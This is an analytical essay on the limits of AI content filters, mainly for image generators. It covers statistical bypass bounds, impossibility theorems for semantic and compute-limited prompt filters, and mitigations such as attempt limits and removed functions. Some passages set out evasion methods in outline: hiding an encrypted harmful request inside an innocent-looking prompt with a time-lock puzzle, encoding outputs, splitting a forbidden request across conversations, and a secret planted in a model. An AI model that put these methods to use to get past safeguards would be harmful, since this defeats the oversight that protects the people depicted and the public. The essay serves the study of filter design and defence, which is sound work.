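A low average bypass rate doesn't imply that no wording reliably gets past the filter. Suppose a vendor's filter is meant to block teapots, and there are 10 million ways to ask for one, which work 0.01% of the time on average. That average is possible if 1,000 wordings always work and the rest never do. If the vendor then tests 3,000 wordings at random, it has about a 74% chance of finding none that work. In that case, the rule of three lets it say with 95% confidence that the average is below about 0.1%, which is true even though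 1,000 wordings still always work.

Nobody can test every prompt, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to check.

A low average bypass rate *ε* does give some protection if real users send roughly the same mix of prompts as the test. If they send no prompt more than *K* times as often as the test did, their bypass rate is at most *K* × *ε*. With a tested rate of 1% and *K* = 5, the limit is 5%. But for an adaptive tester who sends only one of the 10 million equally likely wordings, *K* is 10 million, so the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

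### Filtering by meaning

Some computer scientists have argued that no adequate filter exists for certain systems. This is a stronger claim than the earlier one, that testing could not confirm a perfect filter even if one existed. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers text models and distinguishes *syntactic* filters, which look for patterns such as words on a blocklist, from *semantic* filters, which classify text by its meaning. Image policies mostly forbid kinds of picture rather than particular words, so enforcing them requires semantic filtering.

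Glukhov and colleagues base their first argument on Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. It shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that must judge programs by what they do will therefore fail on some of them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also has little bearing on a finished picture, which isn't a program. A prompt filter has a similar problem, though, because it must predict what the model will draw, and the only sure way to find out is to run the model. An image service can do that and check the result with an output filter.

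The second argument assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes to its answer. It also counts a coded text as forbidden if the original is forbidden and the recipient can decode it. Suppose a filter allows text A and forbids text B. Some code turns B into A, and a user who knows that code could read A as B, so the filter must forbid A as well. The same reasoning applies to every allowed text, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

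Much of this conclusion follows from the definition. By the same standard, a library would have to withdraw every book, because someone could invent a code that turns any book into a forbidden one. The argument matters more in practice for general codes such as encryption, which a user can apply without knowing the answer in advance. Even then, a filter that also checks the prompt can look for the instruction to encode. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover filters that combine several sources of information, as OpenAI's monitor for Images 2.5 does.

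Third, a user can split a forbidden request into harmless parts and send each in a separate conversation. In the teapot example, someone could ask for a spout, a handle and a round pot, then join them in a photo editor. This works against any filter that judges each conversation alone, but the user has to know how the parts fit together and do some of the work.

Even a filter that permits only two different answers leaks one bit of forbidden material per answer. A one-megabyte picture contains about 8 million bits, so extracting one this way is impractical.

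### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter checks every request, so vendors want it to use much less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap in compute can be enough to make a prompt filter fail.

The theorem assumes a varied source of innocent prompts and a filter that runs much faster than the model and accepts nearly all of those prompts. The filter's designers can query the model during development, but the filter cannot use the model's internal workings. For any such source, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output, while no fast filter can tell the two sources apart. The filter's recall on the adversarial prompts can therefore barely exceed its false positive rate on the innocent ones. For example,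 a filter that blocks 2% of innocent prompts catches only about 2% of the adversarial ones.

The proof depends on a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, picks a starting number *r*, and asks for the result of squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* at each step:

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

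With *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, a solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker, who knows the primes, can reduce the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and then compute 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and millions of squarings, the difference in time becomes enormous, and extra computers don't help the solver because each squaring needs the previous result.

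The rest of the construction hides a puzzle inside an ordinary prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its next word. The attacker generates an innocent prompt, perhaps a question about gardening, with these digits in place of the random numbers.
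3. The target model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter can recover the digits too, but it has no time to solve the puzzle.

The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but it doesn't show that any company sells one. Ball and colleagues call their model contrived, and an ordinary image generator doesn't search its prompts for hidden puzzles. They point out, however, that weaknesses that seemed artificial have caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. That is a fair reason not to ignore the result, but it doesn't make this weakness likely.

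The theorem doesn't apply to two kinds of filter. One has as much computing power as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask who would make sure that such a filter was itself safe. The other uses the model's internal workings, which a company can access in its own generator but an outside supplier often can't. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) likewise limit the conclusion to external filters that are weaker than the model.

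### How secure the assumptions are

Nobody has proved that the puzzle lacks a shortcut, and anyone who could factor *n* would have one. RSA, a widely used encryption method, also depends on numbers like *n* being hard to factor, so an advance against RSA could undermine the theorem.

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies did not say which cryptography. The accompanying guidance still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that the discoveries probably affect 256-bit elliptic curves, which differ from RSA, and that RSA "might" be fine for now.

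Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, was more worried. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that he advised people to assume RSA was affected, though Shostack (2026) notes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that he soon retreated to recommending the official guidance. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cyber agency confirmed a new and valid discovery but would not identify the algorithms. No one has publicly broken the puzzle, but there is more reason to doubt its security than there was in November.

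Some newer time-lock puzzles depend on lattice problems instead. Anthropic published an attack on certain lattice cryptography on 30 November, but it requires a quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A review panel found no quantum improvement against less structured lattices (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Lattice-based puzzles therefore look safe for now, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem works with them.

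One version of the argument needs no cryptographic assumption. If the attacker and the model share a secret string that the filter lacks, the attacker can use it to disguise one harmful request perfectly, even from a filter with unlimited computing power. Someone must first have planted the secret in the model, so this version applies more to tampering than to clever prompts. If someone found a shortcut for the puzzle, the proof of the main theorem would fail, but existing filters would not improve.

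### What carries over from text to pictures

The prompt-filter theorem is about text models, but it probably extends to some image services. Their prompts are still text, and a service could in principle include a chat model that solves the puzzle and then prompts the image model for the hidden picture. A diffusion model alone seems unlikely to solve the puzzle, because it runs a fixed series of steps suited to removing noise. The argument about codes is harder to extend, because it assumes a model that can follow exact instructions, and image models don't reliably do that for every pixel. A chat product that can also run code on pictures might meet this assumption.

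Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters. It covers filters that run longer than the model, but only where harm is hard to judge from the output. They point out that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Most people can recognise a gory picture in a second, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a filter to miss it.

Consent is different, because the picture may not show whether the person in it agreed. As with the hijab edits, that person and a stranger can send identical requests. A filter must treat these alike, apart from chance, so if it blocks 90% of the strangers' requests, it also blocks 90% of those from the people pictured. More computing power would not help, but evidence of who is asking might.

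Another of their results concerns filters that rewrite prompts, as DALL·E 3's language model did. A hidden instruction can survive rewriting if there is a way to mark text that survives the same edits. A thorough paraphrase may change far more than such a mark can survive, so the result is weak evidence against rewriting in practice.

### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

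The unprovable statement in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than a given length. This concerns how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful, so a filter can block the prompt without proving the statement. For example, a service that accepts only ten approved prompts, and always returns the same harmless picture for each, cannot prove such statements either, but it has a finite set of rules and no bypass through the prompt. The announcement may well be right about commercial chatbots, but the proof does not establish it.

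Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update regularly, and prepare to recover quickly. He told NIST that the goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

### Do cost, deterrence and time answer the theorems?

The impossibility results concern worst cases, so they explain very little of what happened in 2026. Mindgard changed a word or two of a joke prompt, and Reuters' reporters made plain requests. Neither needed a code or a puzzle. A better filter would have stopped these failures, so a vendor cannot cite a theorem to excuse them. But an adaptive tester looks for the worst case, so a filter's good average performance gives little assurance against one.

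Filters can make a forbidden picture take longer to get. If a patch reduces the success rate from 10% to 0.1% per attempt, a user needs an average of 1,000 attempts instead of 10. At 20 seconds each, that takes about five and a half hours instead of about three minutes. Most people would give up, unless they could automate the attempts.

The protection is much weaker if people share what they find. If 10,000 people use a prompt that took 1,000 attempts to discover, the search took an average of two seconds per user. Mindgard's prompt also worked on a second company's product. Sharing is a reason to block a prompt that is spreading, even with a per-pattern patch, because the patch stops people who only copy.

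The evidence that filters deter casual misuse is better, though incomplete. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the kind of blunt request that Grok usually accepted. If attempts are independent, a casual user who gives up after three refusals has about a 3% chance of success at Sunburst's average rate, and about a 96% chance at the rate from Reuters' second round with Grok. These rates come from different prompts, so the comparison is only rough, but the gap is very large. The comparison doesn't show what users do after they are refused.

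Allowing more time for detection is especially useful against the limit in the puzzle theorem, because the theorem covers filters that must run much faster than the model. An overnight review can take as long as the model did and solve the puzzle. It can also check the account's earlier requests for a forbidden picture split across several conversations. However, the user may already have saved the picture. A review also needs a reason to look closely at a request that passed every filter, and someone who copies a working prompt leaves no trail of failed attempts.

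Account bans limit the number of attempts. At a success rate of 1.09% per attempt, a user banned after ten attempts has about a 10% chance of success, but one with ten accounts has about 67%. Bans also affect innocent users. Someone who makes 1,000 harmless requests a year at a false positive rate of 1% gets ten wrong blocks on average, so a rule that bans anyone with ten blocks in a year would ban about half of such users. Counting blocks within an hour would be fairer, but could still ban innocent users if one refusal leads to several more.

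### Guarantees that are possible

No vendor can promise that an open-ended image generator will never make a forbidden picture, but narrower promises are possible:

| Kind of guarantee | Example | What it depends on | Does it hold against an adaptive tester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of prompts from a stated population produce a forbidden picture | Random sampling, an accurate judge and an unchanged product | No |
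| Limit on attempts | No account can make more than 20 pictures a day | One person being unable to open many accounts | For the number of pictures, but not for their content |
| Removed function | The service accepts no uploaded photographs | No other route to the same function | Yes |

A statistical bound is the easiest guarantee to obtain, but it also goes out of date the fastest. The vendor must say how it chose the test prompts, because a bound measured on prompts describing teapots in English gives no assurance about prompts in Welsh. The vendor must also repeat the test whenever it changes a model or filter, since a bound measured on Images 2.0 would not apply to Images 2.5 or 2.6.

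A limit of 20 attempts a day guarantees that one account can make at most 20 forbidden pictures a day. A stronger guarantee requires an upper bound *p* on the chance that any single attempt succeeds, whatever the tester has learned. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then at most *n* × *p*, even if the attempts are not independent. With 20 attempts and a *p* of 0.01%, that is 0.2%. Finding *p* is difficult because a fixed test set measures an average, while the bound must hold in the worst case. Paid subscriptions or identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, but only if they cover every route to the generator, which SpaceXAI's January paywall on X did not.

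Removing a function gives the strongest guarantee, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting how users will word their requests. A service that gives users no way to submit a photograph cannot edit a stranger's holiday photo. The guarantee covers only edits, because the service might still draw a recognisable celebrity from a written description. It also requires the function to be completely absent. OpenAI's 2025 ban on editing realistic photographs of children left editing available for any photograph that the classifier missed.

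A vendor can also replace free text with a list of approved prompts, an approach that Glukhov and colleagues describe for text models. A greeting-card site that offers 40 scenes in 25 styles has 1,000 combinations. Image models start from random noise, so the same prompt can produce different pictures unless the site also fixes the noise for each combination. Staff can then check all 1,000 pictures before any customer sees them, but customers can choose only from those pictures.
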